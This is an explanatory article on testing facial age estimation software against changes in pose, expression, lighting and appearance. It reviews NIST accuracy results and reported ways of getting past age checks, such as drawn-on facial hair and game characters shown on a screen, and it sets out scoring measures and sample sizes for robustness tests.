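# Testing facial age estimation against changes of pose, expression, lighting and appearance

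## How a face scan becomes an age decision

Facial age estimation software predicts a person's age from an image of their face without identifying them. A model trained on photographs of people of known age estimates the age of a new face in years, and a website, shop till or official compares that estimate with an age limit. Face recognition, by contrast, compares two images to establish whether they show the same person. A passport check uses a recorded date of birth, whereas age estimation software has only the signs of age visible in an image taken at one moment. A turned head, a grimace, different lighting or drawn-on stubble can therefore change the estimate, and close to an age limit a small change is enough to affect whether someone passes the check.

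POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology briefings, lists Instagram, Sony PlayStation and OnlyFans among the platforms that use facial age estimation, and mentions trials at supermarket self-checkouts and in immigration enforcement. Much of the British demand comes from the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms hosting pornography or content that encourages self-harm to keep children out. The age limit varies with the purpose, from 13 for an Instagram or Facebook account to 18 for pornography in Britain and 21 for alcohol in most of the United States. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* that some services need the opposite check, for example that a person is young enough for a teenagers' chat room. Their paper is the main report on a continuing public test of age estimation software by the US National Institute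 of Standards and Technology (NIST), and most independent accuracy figures in the field come from that test.

### From the camera to a number

Suppose a 16-year-old opens a service with an age limit of 18 and holds up a phone. The camera records a still image or a short video. The amount of facial detail in the recording depends on the lens, lighting, distance and file compression. The eyes are on average 69 pixels apart in the visa photographs that NIST uses and 38 pixels apart in its webcam pictures from border crossings, so the webcam pictures have far fewer pixels to show fine skin texture.

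Next, a face detector finds the face and crops the picture around it. The software then usually aligns the crop by locating landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, and rotating and scaling the image so that they fall in roughly the same places every time. Alignment can correct roll (tilting the head towards a shoulder) because roll rotates the face within the flat image. It cannot correct yaw (turning the head sideways) or pitch (nodding it up or down) in the same way, because both hide part of the face and change the apparent shape of the rest.

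Some products have a filter to reject poor images, but most of the algorithms in NIST's test produced an age estimate for almost every photograph. Hanaoka and colleagues add that a deep neural network will process any array of pixels, whatever they show. An unsuitable image therefore tends to produce an ordinary-looking age estimate with no warning.

The aligned face then goes into the estimator, which is a neural network. Its earlier layers convert the pixels into a long list of numbers describing the face, and the last layer converts that list into an estimated age. The algorithms that NIST timed took between about 27 milliseconds and 1.2 seconds for the whole calculation on one processor core.

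The estimator learns to estimate age from age-labelled photographs. During training, the network produces an age for each photograph, a formula scores how far that age is from the label, and a procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the score. After many repetitions, the network gives good estimates for faces like those in the training set. Using any pixel pattern that correlates with age in the training photographs will lower the score, whether or not the pattern comes from biological ageing. In *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) give facial hair as the obvious example. A model can treat it as strong evidence of age because it correlates with adulthood, but it is easy to fake.

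Developers set up the network's last layer for either regression or classification. A regression layer outputs a single age. A classification layer outputs a probability for each age class, such as 10–19, 20–29 and 30–39, and a further step has to turn these probabilities into one number. Sarridis and colleagues use the expected value for the classification-based vision models in their study, multiplying each class's age by its probability and adding the results.

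estimated age = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₖaₖ

Suppose the network gives our 16-year-old a probability of 0.70 for the class 10–19, 0.25 for 20–29 and 0.05 for 30–39, and that 14.5, 24.5 and 34.5 represent the three classes. The estimate is then 0.70 × 14.5 + 0.25 × 24.5 + 0.05 × 34.5 = 18.0 years, even though the network assigned most of the probability to the correct class. If some cue in the image shifts another 0.10 of probability from the teenage class to the one above it, the estimate rises by a year.

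### From the number to a decision

The system lets the person through only if the estimated age is at or above the threshold. NIST also let developers submit a separate function that returns yes or no instead of an age, but Hanaoka and colleagues found that these classifiers did no better than estimating an age and comparing it with the threshold.

With a threshold of 18, the system admits the 16-year-old, whose estimated age is 18.0. Because errors of this size are common, operators usually set the threshold higher than the law requires. This higher threshold is called a challenge age, and it is usually 25 for a legal limit of 18. The system sends anyone with an estimate below 25 to a second check, such as an identity document, instead of refusing them outright. The 16-year-old would then have to show a document, but so would most people aged 19 or 22, even though they are over the legal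 limit.

A false positive is an underage person the system passes as old enough. The false positive rate is the share of underage people the system passes, and the true negative rate is the share it stops, so the two add up to 100%. Both rates depend on the threshold and on the ages of the underage people in the test.

Vendors and journalists more often quote the mean absolute error, the average distance in years between estimated and true age, ignoring direction:

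mean absolute error = (1/N) × Σ |estimated age − true age|

It is a reasonable summary of how close the estimates are to people's true ages, but a poor guide to who passes a threshold. The following example applies each of three invented estimators to ten people aged exactly 16, with a threshold of 18.

| Estimator | Estimates for the ten people | Mean absolute error | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
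| A | five at 14.5, five at 17.5 | 1.5 years | 100% |
| B | seven at 16, three at 21 | 1.5 years | 70% |
| C | ten at 13 | 3.0 years | 100% |

A and B have the same average error, but B admits three of the ten. C has twice the average error and admits nobody, because all its wrong estimates are too low. The number admitted depends on how many estimates are too high by two years or more, which the average error does not show.

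Real algorithms with the same mean absolute error can also pass different shares of minors. In the August 2025 edition of NIST's report, one algorithm from Cyberlink and one from Unissey both had a mean absolute error of 3.7 years on immigration photographs of girls aged 14 to 17. At a threshold of 25, the Cyberlink algorithm passed 2.3% of the girls and the Unissey algorithm passed 12.7%.

### How accurate the software is now

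The newest results come from NIST's update of 6 November 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* reports that the lowest mean absolute error across all ages is 2.3 years, from an algorithm by ROC that puts 71% of its estimates within three years of the true age. The test set is about 6.2 million visa photographs taken in Mexico. On the same set, the best algorithm had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years in 2014 and 3.1 years in May 2024, when NIST published the first report of the current series. Accuracy has therefore improved, at least on posed photographs of one national population.

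Errors are smaller for teenagers. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, the best algorithm, from Innovatrics, has a mean absolute error of 1.45 years, and Idemia's has 1.47. Innovatrics' previous entry ranked 24th for this age group, yet its overall error was nearly the same, which suggests that an all-ages score is a poor guide to performance on teenagers. Newer versions can also be less accurate, as with Shufti's latest algorithm, whose overall error is 5.7 years, up from 4.0.

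Other sources report worse results near the age limit. POST cites Home Office guidance that puts the error of the best systems at around 2.5 years at the boundary between 16 and 18, with consistently higher errors for female faces. It also reports the supplier Yoti's figure of 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17. On NIST's immigration photographs, Yoti's July 2025 algorithm was off by 1.6 years for boys aged 14 to 17 and by 3.1 years for girls. Yoti's figure and the NIST results don't contradict each other, because the age bands and photographs differ, but a buyer who has seen only Yoti's figure would not expect the larger errors on NIST's photographs.

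Even with an average error of 1.45 years, about 14% of people who have just turned 16, two years under the limit, would be estimated at 18 or older if the errors followed a bell curve centred on the true age. If the curve were centred one year higher and the average error stayed the same, the share would be about 25%. These shares are calculated, not measured, but upward shifts of this kind do occur. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy*, an analysis of the August 2026 results, found a broad tendency to overestimate younger people's ages, and two of the most accurate algorithms overestimated teenagers' ages markedly.

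The August 2025 edition reports measured false positive rates by single year of age for 33 algorithms at a challenge age of 25. Immigration staff took the photographs in an office under favourable conditions, with dedicated lighting, a plain background, a nearly frontal pose and no glasses. The rates are averages over both sexes and six regions of birth.

| True age | Lowest false positive rate | Middle algorithm | Highest |
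|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 24.6% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 2.9% | 33.6% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 4.7% | 44.4% |
| 17 | 1.9% | 7.8% | 52.2% |

A mid-ranked algorithm thus mistakes roughly one in thirteen 17-year-olds for someone 25 or older, an error of at least seven years. The rate also rises more than fourfold between ages 14 and 17, so a test that includes many 14-year-olds will make any product look safer than it is for those just under the limit. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports a lowest rate of 1.7% at this challenge age for May 2026, with a margin of one percentage point. The article does not give the ages behind that figure, so it cannot be compared with the table.

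### Where the errors come from

Two estimates can be wrong by the same amount for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

Some error comes from ordinary variation between images, without anyone trying to mislead the system. NIST obtained portraits from the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000, always holding the camera the same way with both hands. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on 1,991 of these portraits. The estimates changed by one to three years on average from one photograph to the next, depending on the algorithm, although Kalina had aged only a day. The likely causes are clothing, hair, room light and sensor noise, and estimates from NIST's video recordings vary similarly from frame to frame. The six algorithms in the original report also overestimated Kalina's age by about five years throughout,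 an error that taking another photograph would not remove.

It is unclear how far developers can reduce this variation. Face recognition is now highly insensitive to pose, light and expression, but it depends on features that stay fixed for a given person, whereas age changes. Hanaoka and colleagues leave open whether age estimation can become as insensitive, and suggest that keeping the errors within bounds may be enough for age limits.

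An altered live face is the real user in front of the camera with a changed pose, expression or appearance. The change in the pixels may be no larger than in ordinary variation, since a deliberate smile can look the same as a spontaneous one. But ordinary variation raises some age estimates and lowers others, while a user trying to pass the age check will keep whatever raises the estimate. Sarridis and colleagues formally express the requirement that a robust system should reach the same decision with and without drawn stubble or lipstick, because neither changes the user's true age.

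With a substituted face, the camera captures another person, a photo, a screen, a mask or a rendered character instead of the user. The estimate may be accurate but for the wrong face, as when a picture of a 40-year-old yields an estimate of 40, so a more accurate estimator would not help. Liveness checks, which test whether a living person is in front of the camera, are meant to catch this problem. They can correctly pass an altered live face because it belongs to a living person.

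NIST's accuracy figures cover only ordinary variation. The test excludes live sessions in which a person can try again, as well as disguises, cosmetics and other presentation attacks, which are things shown to the camera to make a biometric system decide wrongly. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, a set of conference slides on the test, says it also excludes liveness checks and fallback methods, but notes that deployed systems usually need attack detection coupled to the estimator. Preventing injection, in which someone feeds the software an image that bypasses the camera, is a separate problem of securing the device and its connection to the service.

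## Choosing what to test: failures reported from real age checks

NIST's test covers only ordinary variation, so anyone testing a product has to decide which tricks to test it against. News reports, surveys and interviews with children describe many tricks that people say have worked on real services. These accounts are useful for choosing what to test, but they are poor evidence of how much a trick changes the estimated age, because almost none of them records what the software estimated before the trick.

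Without that earlier estimate, an ordinary error looks the same as a successful trick. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, even an estimator as accurate as the best in NIST's test would pass about 14% of bare-faced people who are two years under the limit. Suppose a hundred 14-year-olds each try a useless trick once on a service with a limit of 16. About 14 would get in and probably tell their friends that the trick worked, while the other 86 would have little reason to mention it.

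The reports also differ widely in how strong their evidence is. A trick counts as a reproducible demonstration when several named people repeat it on a known service and get the same result. A journalist's test is a single attempt with a recorded outcome. A child's or parent's own account is first-hand, but nobody else saw the scan. Anything a person has only heard about or seen in a clip counts here as a rumour, even if it later turns out to be true.

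### A game character at Discord and Reddit

The best-documented case dates from 25 July 2025, the day the Online Safety Act's child-protection duties took effect in Britain. Discord, a chat service, had begun asking British users for a face scan or an identity document before showing them adult material. Its supplier, k-ID, gets its age estimation software from Privately. That day Dany Sterkhov posted on X that the check accepted the hero of the video game *Death Stranding*, shown on a screen. PC Gamer's *Brits can get around Discord's age verification* reports that a staff member tried the same thing within hours and passed in about thirty seconds. Warren's *Reddit and Discord’s UK age verification can be defeated* (2025), published in The Verge on 28 July, reports that the character also passed the check at Reddit, which used a different supplier, Persona.

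Discord's check told users to open and close their mouths, and Reddit's asked for a facial movement, according to The Express Tribune's *Players in UK are bypassing age verification using Death Stranding 2*. A user cannot produce these movements with a still photograph but can with a game character. PC Gamer thought the prompt seemed to rule out a picture on a magazine cover.

PC Gamer's article includes no reply from Discord or k-ID. It notes that k-ID, which says it keeps no video selfies after the check, cannot later find out whose face it passed. GamesRadar+ reports that Discord has also assured users that the selfie never leaves their device. This protects users' privacy, but an operator may then have no record from which to count this kind of failure, so testing beforehand matters more.

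Three named people got the same result at Discord, so the demonstration is reproducible. But PC Gamer's staff are all adults, and the character has the face of an adult actor. The software may well have estimated the age of that face correctly, even though it was not the user's. The case is good evidence that a moving face on a screen could get past two suppliers' checks in July 2025, but it doesn't show how the same software would treat a 15-year-old with stubble drawn on. Later versions of the software may also behave differently.

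### Makeup and drawn-on facial hair at Roblox

Roblox, a games platform popular with children, made a face scan compulsory for chat worldwide in January 2026, with Persona as its supplier. Roblox uses the scan to place users in chats for their own age group, so overestimates and underestimates both matter. An underestimate could put an adult in a chat for children.

Complaints that the check was easy to fool appeared within about a week. *Roblox age verification is fooled by shockingly simple tactics, users say* (2026), a 14 January article that survives as a repost by Creative Collaboration, attributes the claim to users in its headline. The Daily Dot covered a trick that players called "old people makeup". FinalBoss' *Roblox's Facial Age Verification* lists drawn-on facial hair, avatars and photos of celebrities as ways to fool the check, drawing on other people's videos and reports.

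Roblox told the Daily Dot that its process is "built to see through these tactics", with liveness signals and fraud checks designed to flag makeup and digital filters. It said it had also begun testing repeat checks for users whose behaviour does not fit their declared age. Roblox also told Ofcom, the British regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, that independent laboratories had tested and certified Persona's technology. Its statement to the Daily Dot did not include how often the checks catch a face wearing makeup, which a buyer would need to know.

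The evidence for the Roblox facial-hair claim is very weak. A clip can show a pencilled moustache followed by a successful check, but viewers can't verify the user's age and don't see the failed attempts. The claim is still worth testing because the laboratory results of Sarridis and colleagues make it plausible.

FinalBoss also cites a finding by Wired that sellers were advertising age-verified Roblox accounts, some listed with verified ages as low as nine. Someone who buys an account never faces the camera, so no test of the estimator would detect this problem.

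### Teenagers at Snapchat in Australia

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Snapchat users in Australia can choose between a bank-based check, an identity document and a selfie for facial age estimation, according to Snap's *Implementing Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Law*. k-ID supplies this selfie check too.

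Shortly before the law took effect, the BBC reported that a 13-year-old girl had passed Snapchat's check with a photo of her mother. She had also heard of somebody using a picture of Beyoncé. k-ID called the girl's story "extremely improbable" because its software can detect still images, and Privately's chief executive said that a photo was highly unlikely to work. Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation spoof, VPN bypass claims called into question* notes that the BBC did not say whether it had confirmed the claim. Both companies disputing the girl's account have a commercial interest in the matter, and neither side has published a recording or a test result. Australian officials have since acknowledged that the absence of a liveness check contributed to false results, according to Digital Watch's *Australia steps up platform scrutiny after mass Snapchat removals*. If they meant Snapchat's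 check, their remark is hard to reconcile with what k-ID and Privately said.

Other reports concern the use of another living person's face. Mediaweek's *Snapchat touts safety as under-16 age-check loopholes emerge* (2026) cites a Sydney Morning Herald report that a 12-year-old girl had verified her account. It says that, for privacy reasons, the system does not compare the scanned face with the age or gender on the account. A separate Mediaweek article cites Australian Financial Review claims that some users pass the check with the face of an older friend or sibling. A liveness check would not prevent this, because the friend or sibling is alive and in front of the camera.

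The most useful Snapchat story for planning a test may be one without any reported trick. In *Australian Social Media Ban for Teens*, Preuss and Bravo describe a mother whose 14-year-old son changed the birthday on his account and took the k-ID selfie. The software estimated his age as 23. If he had been wearing a false beard, people would probably have attributed the error to the beard. The mother is the only source for the story, but a nine-year overestimate is possible on NIST's figures, where a mid-ranked algorithm puts 1.7% of 14-year-olds at 25 or older.

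Surveys of how many Australian children still use social media platforms do not show how often face scans fail. The University of Sydney's *Australia banned under-16s from social media* reports a finding by eSafety, the national online safety regulator, that about 70% of children who had accounts on the main platforms before the ban were still using them. But the regulator's head concedes that many "were never even asked to age verify". The same article cites a survey by the data firm Pureprofile in which 31% of children said they had ever had a face scan, and about half of those had passed. This result is more relevant, but it does not separate mistaken age estimates from passes that children got by tricking the scan. The 1,025 people surveyed also included parents and teachers, so the group of scanned children must have been fairly small.

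### What fifteen Australian teenagers told researchers

Newspapers usually print one striking case, while *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues, 2026) reports longer discussions with 15 children aged 12 to 16. The researchers recruited the children through school newsletters and ran five in-person focus groups between December 2025 and February 2026, just after the Australian law took effect. Each group had two to four members and lasted up to an hour. The researchers transcribed the discussions and sorted what the children said into themes.

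Many of the children had never faced a check, or had lost an account and logged back in a few days later. The face-scan stories vary a good deal in quality. A 16-year-old boy said he had done his younger sister's Snapchat scan himself, a first-hand account of a substituted face. A 15-year-old described people holding a phone in front of a video of somebody else's scan. A 12-year-old said "someone" had worn a Santa beard and passed. Another boy had heard that people online used mascara as facial hair, and that the software then automatically took them for adults. The last three are rumours, though children get the idea from stories like these. Participants named friends, social media and online searches as their sources.

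Only one participant, a 14-year-old boy, described changing his own face. He did his Snapchat scan in the dark, tried to look serious and sucked in his cheeks, and he passed. He thought the darkness helped most. But he changed the lighting and his expression together, so his account can't show how much either one helped, and nobody knows his estimated age or whether he would have passed in daylight with a relaxed face.

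The wider claim that odd expressions or exaggerated poses fool age checks does not appear to be backed by any measured case from a live service. Nobody seems to have published age estimates for the same child with and without a grimace or turned head. This lack of evidence is a reason to measure the effect rather than assume it is zero. Some services also prompt unusual expressions themselves. If a check tells people to open their mouths, it will record every honest user with an open mouth, so a tester should find out whether the estimator uses those frames.

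Nansen and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were middle-class city children, and that in a group some will exaggerate to impress the others while quieter ones keep back what they know. They collected no quantitative data. They set out to study how children understand and get around the rules, so they had no reason to watch a scan or record an estimate. The study is useful for the range of tricks it describes, but it can't be used to estimate how often any of them works.

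### The pencil moustache and the 32%

In May 2026 the press reported that a British boy had got past a face scan with a moustache. According to Euronews (2026), the boy was 12 and the check verified him as 15. Fortune (2026) reported the use of drawn-on facial hair alongside the finding that a third of British children had found ways past age checks.

Both articles draw on *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a report by the British online-safety charity Internet Matters that combines a survey with focus groups. The moustache example is one parent's account of one scan. In a focus group in February 2026, a mother said she had caught her son drawing the moustache with an eyebrow pencil, "and it verified him as 15 years old". The published quotation does not include the service, supplier or date, so no company can be asked to respond.

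We also don't know what age the software would have estimated from the boy's bare face, so the pencil may have added three years or nothing. Another boy, aged 12, said in one of the children's groups that Roblox's check had put him at 15 too, and he mentioned no trick. Even an estimator as accurate as the best in NIST's test would put about 5% of undisguised 12-year-olds at 15 or older, if its errors followed a bell curve. Internet Matters writes that participants reported facial hair as working in multiple instances, but it gives no count. Its seven groups had 44 members, 23 children and 21 parents.

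In a separate survey, Internet Matters questioned 1,270 UK children aged 9 to 16 and their parents online between 15 September and 1 October 2025, and weighted the answers to match the population. Of the children, 46% thought age checks were easy to get past, 17% thought they were difficult, and 32% said they had got past one in the previous two months. The methods that these 32% used were mostly unrelated to face scans.

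| What the child had done | Share of all children | Aimed at a face scan? |
|---|---|---|
| Entered a false birthdate | 13% | No |
| Used someone else's login | 9% | No |
| Used someone else's device | 8% | No |
| Used a virtual private network, which hides the user's location | 7% | No |
| Used someone else's identity document | 6% | No |
| Used a random photo to pass a facial age check | 3% | Yes |

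These shares add up to more than 32% because some children had used several methods. The most common method, giving a false birthdate, works on services that ask for a date without estimating age. The 32% therefore does not measure face-scan failures, and quoting it next to the moustache example is misleading. Biometric Update made that mistake when it listed facial hair among the ways the 32% had got through. According to the Age Verification Providers Association's *Response to Internet Matters report*, Internet Matters confirmed to the association that facial hair came up only in the focus groups.

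The association, which represents the companies that sell age checks, is right about the birthdates. But it goes too far in claiming that a drawn moustache should not defeat credible liveness detection, which checks whether a live person is in front of the camera. A boy with a drawn moustache is a live person. The argument works better for the game character, which is not.

Within the 32%, only the children who used a photo, 3% of the whole sample, are relevant to face scans. About 53% of the children had recently encountered an age check, and 37% of those had used a face scan, or roughly 20% of the whole sample. If all the photo users were in that 20%, they would make up about 15% of the children who had faced a scan. This is a rough estimate from rounded answers, and it covers only substituted faces.

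The 46% figure reflects opinions of age checks in general, including birthdate boxes. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the UK government, asked about each method separately. Of the children who had encountered facial age estimation, 73% thought it was effective at keeping out people their age, while 54% of those who had encountered a tick box thought it was ineffective.

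The closest thing to a count of disguises comes from a BMG Research survey of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17, carried out in May 2026. Of these children, 26% had encountered facial age estimation, and 39% had got round an age check of some kind. Some 24% of all the children had done so by pretending to be someone old enough, and 6% of that group said they had used altered images or disguises, which is about 1.4% of all the children surveyed. The true share could be higher, since the details seem to come from an optional question that many children left blank. The category also combines edited photos with physical disguises such as drawn moustaches, which a test would have to treat separately.

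### Turning the reports into conditions to test

The amount of evidence for a trick is a poor guide to how much it matters. The game character has the best evidence because journalists could safely try it themselves. They could not so easily have a 13-year-old with a drawn-on moustache try to get into an adult site. A test should therefore include the weakly documented changes too, each on its own, so that an effect of dim light isn't attributed to a serious expression.

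Tests should also cover repeated attempts. Children told Internet Matters that services did little to stop them from trying again after correctly judging them too young. A trick that works one time in ten is a much more serious problem if the service allows twenty attempts instead of one.

In the table, "live" marks an altered live face. The tester compares its age estimate with the estimate for the same person's bare face. "Substituted" marks a substituted face, and the tester checks whether the system rejects the attempt.

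| Reported change | Best evidence from a real service | Condition to test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Parent's account: 14-year-old estimated at 23 at Snapchat | Live: bare face, relaxed expression, good light, for every participant |
| Drawn-on facial hair | Parent's account of one scan; users' clips at Roblox | Live: moustache and stubble separately, faint and heavy |
| False beard | Rumour | Live: worn beard, natural-looking and obviously fake |
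| Makeup | Users' claims at Roblox; rumour | Live: lipstick alone, ageing makeup alone |
| Dim light | Child's own account at Snapchat, together with a changed expression | Live: relaxed face at several measured light levels |
| Odd expression | The same account; no measured case | Live: serious face, sucked-in cheeks, smile and open mouth, each in good light |
| Exaggerated pose | No measured case | Live: yaw, pitch and roll in steps, one at a time |
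| Trying again | Children's accounts | Live: several scans per person under each condition, with every result on record |
| Still photo | Child's own account at Snapchat, which k-ID disputes; 3% of children in a survey | Substituted: photo on paper and on a screen |
| Moving face on a screen | Reproducible demonstration at Discord; journalist's test at Reddit | Substituted: rendered character and recorded video, with the service's usual movement prompts |
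| Older person's face | First-hand account by a 16-year-old who scanned for his sister | Substituted: an older helper completes the scan for a younger user's account |

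## Designing the test and scoring it

Each live condition in the list above needs a paired test, which compares the same person with and without one change. For example, the tester photographs a 15-year-old's bare face, draws on stubble and photographs him again with the same camera, distance, lamp, pose and expression. Anything that makes the boy look old or young for his age is in both pictures, so it largely cancels out when the tester subtracts one estimate from the other. Comparing one group of boys with stubble to another without it would mix the effect of the stubble with other differences between the groups.

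Both the test conditions and the software can change between scans. Daylight fades and children get bored, so the order of the scans should be randomized for each participant. Shen, Duong and colleagues (2026), who simulated cosmetic disguises in *Can a Teenager Fool an AI?*, warn that suppliers continuously update commercial models without guaranteeing a fixed version. A tester should therefore run each person's scans close together and record the date and software version.

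If the supplier will release the estimated age, recording it alongside the pass or refusal lets a tester score the same scans at thresholds of 16, 18 and 25 without calling participants back. Scans that return no estimate need their own category because they are neither passes nor findings that the person is too young.

### Four ways to score the same scans

In a hypothetical example, 200 children under 18 scan their bare faces with software that passes anyone whose estimated age is 18 or over. The software stops 170 of them and wrongly passes 30. Each child then makes the same change to their appearance and scans again.

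| | Stopped after the change | Passed after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before | 136 | 34 | 170 |
| Passed before | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 54 | 200 |

The flip rate is the share of correctly stopped children who pass after the change:

flip rate = stopped before and passed after / stopped before = 34/170 = 20%

The net change in the true negative rate compares the shares of all underage people whom the software stops:

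net change = (stopped after − stopped before) / all underage people = (146 − 170)/200 = −12 percentage points

The true negative rate falls from 85% to 73%. This net change is smaller than the flip rate, partly because its denominator is larger and partly because the 10 children who went from passing to being stopped offset some of the 34 who went the other way.

This offsetting can hide flips altogether. In one test by Sarridis and colleagues, digital eye makeup caused a model to pass 3.7% of the children it had correctly stopped, yet the model's true negative rate rose from 67.7% to 74.0%. The rate could rise that much only if the makeup also caused the model to stop about 27% of the children it had wrongly passed.

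The flip rate is more informative for judging whether children can get round a check, because someone who looks younger with makeup can wash it off. If the 200 children could each scan once bare-faced and once with the change, the original 30 and the 34 who flipped would pass at least once. That is 64 children, or 32%, compared with 27% who pass on the altered scan alone.

But a flip rate quoted without the starting true negative rate can make a poor product look good. Suppose product A stops 95% of children when they are bare-faced and has a flip rate of 20%, while product B stops 60% and has a flip rate of 10%. B looks more robust, but it stops only 54% of the children in both scans, compared with 76% for A.

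Mean age shift is the average change in the estimate, in years:

mean age shift = (1/N) × Σ (estimated age after − estimated age before)

The mean shift keeps the sign of each difference in estimated age, so a rise for one person cancels an equal fall for another. If one child's estimate goes from 17.5 to 18.5 and another's from 10 to 9, the mean shift is zero, even though the first child now passes the age check. The mean shift shows whether a change generally raises estimates, and it does not depend on the threshold. However, it is a poor guide to how many people cross the threshold.

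Shen and colleagues introduce a fourth measure, the attack conversion rate:

attack conversion rate = estimated underage before and adult after / all estimated underage before

Unlike the flip rate, the attack conversion rate has a denominator that includes adults whom the software mistakes for minors, and 161 of the 329 faces in the study belong to people aged 18 to 21. Suppose the example also includes 100 adults in that age range. The software at first puts 40 of them under 18, and after the change it correctly puts 24 of those at 18 or over. The attack conversion rate is then (34 + 24)/(170 + 40), or 28%, although the flip rate among the children is still 20%.

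Two conversion rates are comparable only if the test groups are comparable. In the example, adding adults raised the rate by eight points, even though the formula doesn't use true ages and Shen and colleagues describe the measure as independent of the mix of minors and adults. When true ages are known, the flip rate is a more direct way to answer the safety question.

No finished international standard specifies which measures a test report must contain. According to Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem*, an account of a March 2026 workshop, the part of ISO/IEC 27566 on analysis and comparison was still a committee draft. A buyer who reads that a product "resists 80% of attacks" should therefore ask for the numerator and the denominator.

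### Photographing the same face twice

Noah Kalina's daily portraits showed that age estimates vary from one photograph to the next even when nobody changes anything. Some children will therefore cross the threshold in a second photograph whether or not stubble has been added.

A control measures how many results would flip without the change being tested. The simplest control is a second bare-faced photograph of every participant, taken with the same care as the altered one. Suppose that in the example the second photograph flips the result for 12 of the 170 stopped children, or 7%. Then about 7 of the 20 percentage points in the flip rate are ordinary noise, and the stubble accounts for about 13 rather than all 20.

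Noise should have little effect on the net change. If nothing about the children has changed, about as many should move from passing to being stopped as the reverse, so the true negative rate should stay near 85%. A flip rate counts movement in one direction only, so noise can only raise it above zero.

Noise also explains why the choice of faces matters so much. Suppose a second photograph changes an estimate by a random amount that follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of two years. A child first estimated at 17.5 then has a 40% chance of being estimated at 18 or over in the second photograph. The chance is 16% for a first estimate of 16, and 2% for 14. A critic could therefore make a harmless change look serious by testing only faces estimated at 17 or more, and a supplier could hide a product's weaknesses by testing ten-year-olds.

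The remedy is to choose participants by true age before any scan, and to publish the spread of their first estimates along with the flip rate. Deliberately testing mostly faces near the threshold can still be worthwhile, because these children are the most likely to get past the age check. Such a test needs a control that uses the same faces, and its flip rate shouldn't be applied to children in general.

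In tests by Shen and colleagues, simulated makeup had an average attack conversion rate of 37%, but the mean age shift was only 0.05 years. They conclude that makeup selectively pushes people near the threshold over it. Random variation would produce much the same pattern, because increases and decreases would cancel in the average and crossings would be concentrated near the threshold. They report no control run in which the image editor reproduced the faces without adding makeup, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 37% is due to the makeup.

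### Splitting the results by age, sex and skin tone

A single flip rate for "children" depends heavily on which children the tester recruited. In the simulation by Shen and colleagues, few faces of 10- to 12-year-olds crossed an adult threshold of 18 after a single change, while 15- to 17-year-olds were the most vulnerable. Ordinary errors also become more common towards the age limit, so Hanaoka and colleagues recommend testing an operational system on males and females of each age, in the same proportions as among its users.

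Splitting by age requires exact ages, which public photo collections often lack. Sarridis and colleagues used a threshold of 13, but one of their three collections, Adience, gives only age bands. They counted its band from 8 to 13 as underage, so some of the faces they scored as wrongly passed may belong to 13-year-olds, who were old enough. In another collection they used the band from 3 to 9, whose oldest members are three years short of the limit, and results for 12-year-olds might flip more often than results for these younger children.

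Sex matters for two reasons. First, the starting error rates differ, and which sex has the higher rate varies by algorithm. On NIST's immigration photographs of 14- to 17-year-olds, Yoti's July 2025 algorithm passed 0.8% of boys and 5.6% of girls at a challenge age of 25, while an older Neurotechnology algorithm passed 24.8% of boys and 17.8% of girls. Second, the same change in appearance may affect estimates for boys and girls differently. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this for beards, which are conspicuous on a girl's face, but they did not analyse the sexes separately, and an average over both could hide a large effect on boys.

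The case for splitting results by skin tone rests on gaps measured between related groups, such as those defined by region of birth. In Hanaoka's slides, the mean absolute error for people aged 14 to 30 ranges from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. Sarridis and colleagues found that drawn stubble flipped the result for 24.0% of the faces labelled Indian and 13.9% of those labelled East Asian. Pencil and foundation also contrast differently with light and dark skin, so the same product can change a face's appearance differently depending on skin tone.

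Patrick Grother of NIST told the March 2026 workshop that testers often use skin tone as a proxy for ethnicity, but that many other physical characteristics linked to ethnicity also affect age estimates. Two groups with the same skin tone may therefore get quite different estimates. It makes sense to record skin tone, preferably with a measured scale, and to record ancestry separately if participants are willing to give it.

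### How many children are enough

Suppose a supplier draws a moustache on 100 children whom its software had correctly stopped, and the software stops all of them again. The measured flip rate is 0%, but the moustache could still work on other children. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of 100 stops in a row would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is therefore about 3%. When no child passes, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of children tested, so a bound of 1% requires about 300 children.

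These numbers apply to each group about which the tester wants to draw a conclusion. If 100 children are divided by two sexes, four one-year age bands and three ranges of skin tone, each of the 24 groups has about four members. With zero failures among four children, the true flip rate could still be 53%. A tester with a limited budget should decide in advance which few comparisons matter most, and recruit most participants at ages just under the limit.

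When some children do flip, a confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result. Shen and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small groups. For one estimator, they had only 41 faces with the combined disguise, and the conversion rate of 82.9% has an interval from 69% to 92%. For the constructed example, the same method gives about 15% to 27% for the change and 4% to 12% for the control. The two ranges don't overlap, so the change very probably has a real effect, but the true difference may be larger or smaller than 13 points.

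Extra pictures of the same people add less information than pictures of new people, because frames of one face tend to share the same error. NIST's set of frontal videos, which it uses to measure noise, contains 434,230 frames but only 482 people. Treating those frames as separate participants would make the confidence interval far too narrow. Sarridis and colleagues calculate their intervals by bootstrapping. They draw 1,000 random samples from the test set and measure how much the result varies. When each child has several scans, the bootstrap should sample children rather than scans and keep each child's scans together.

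### Drawing on the picture or on the child

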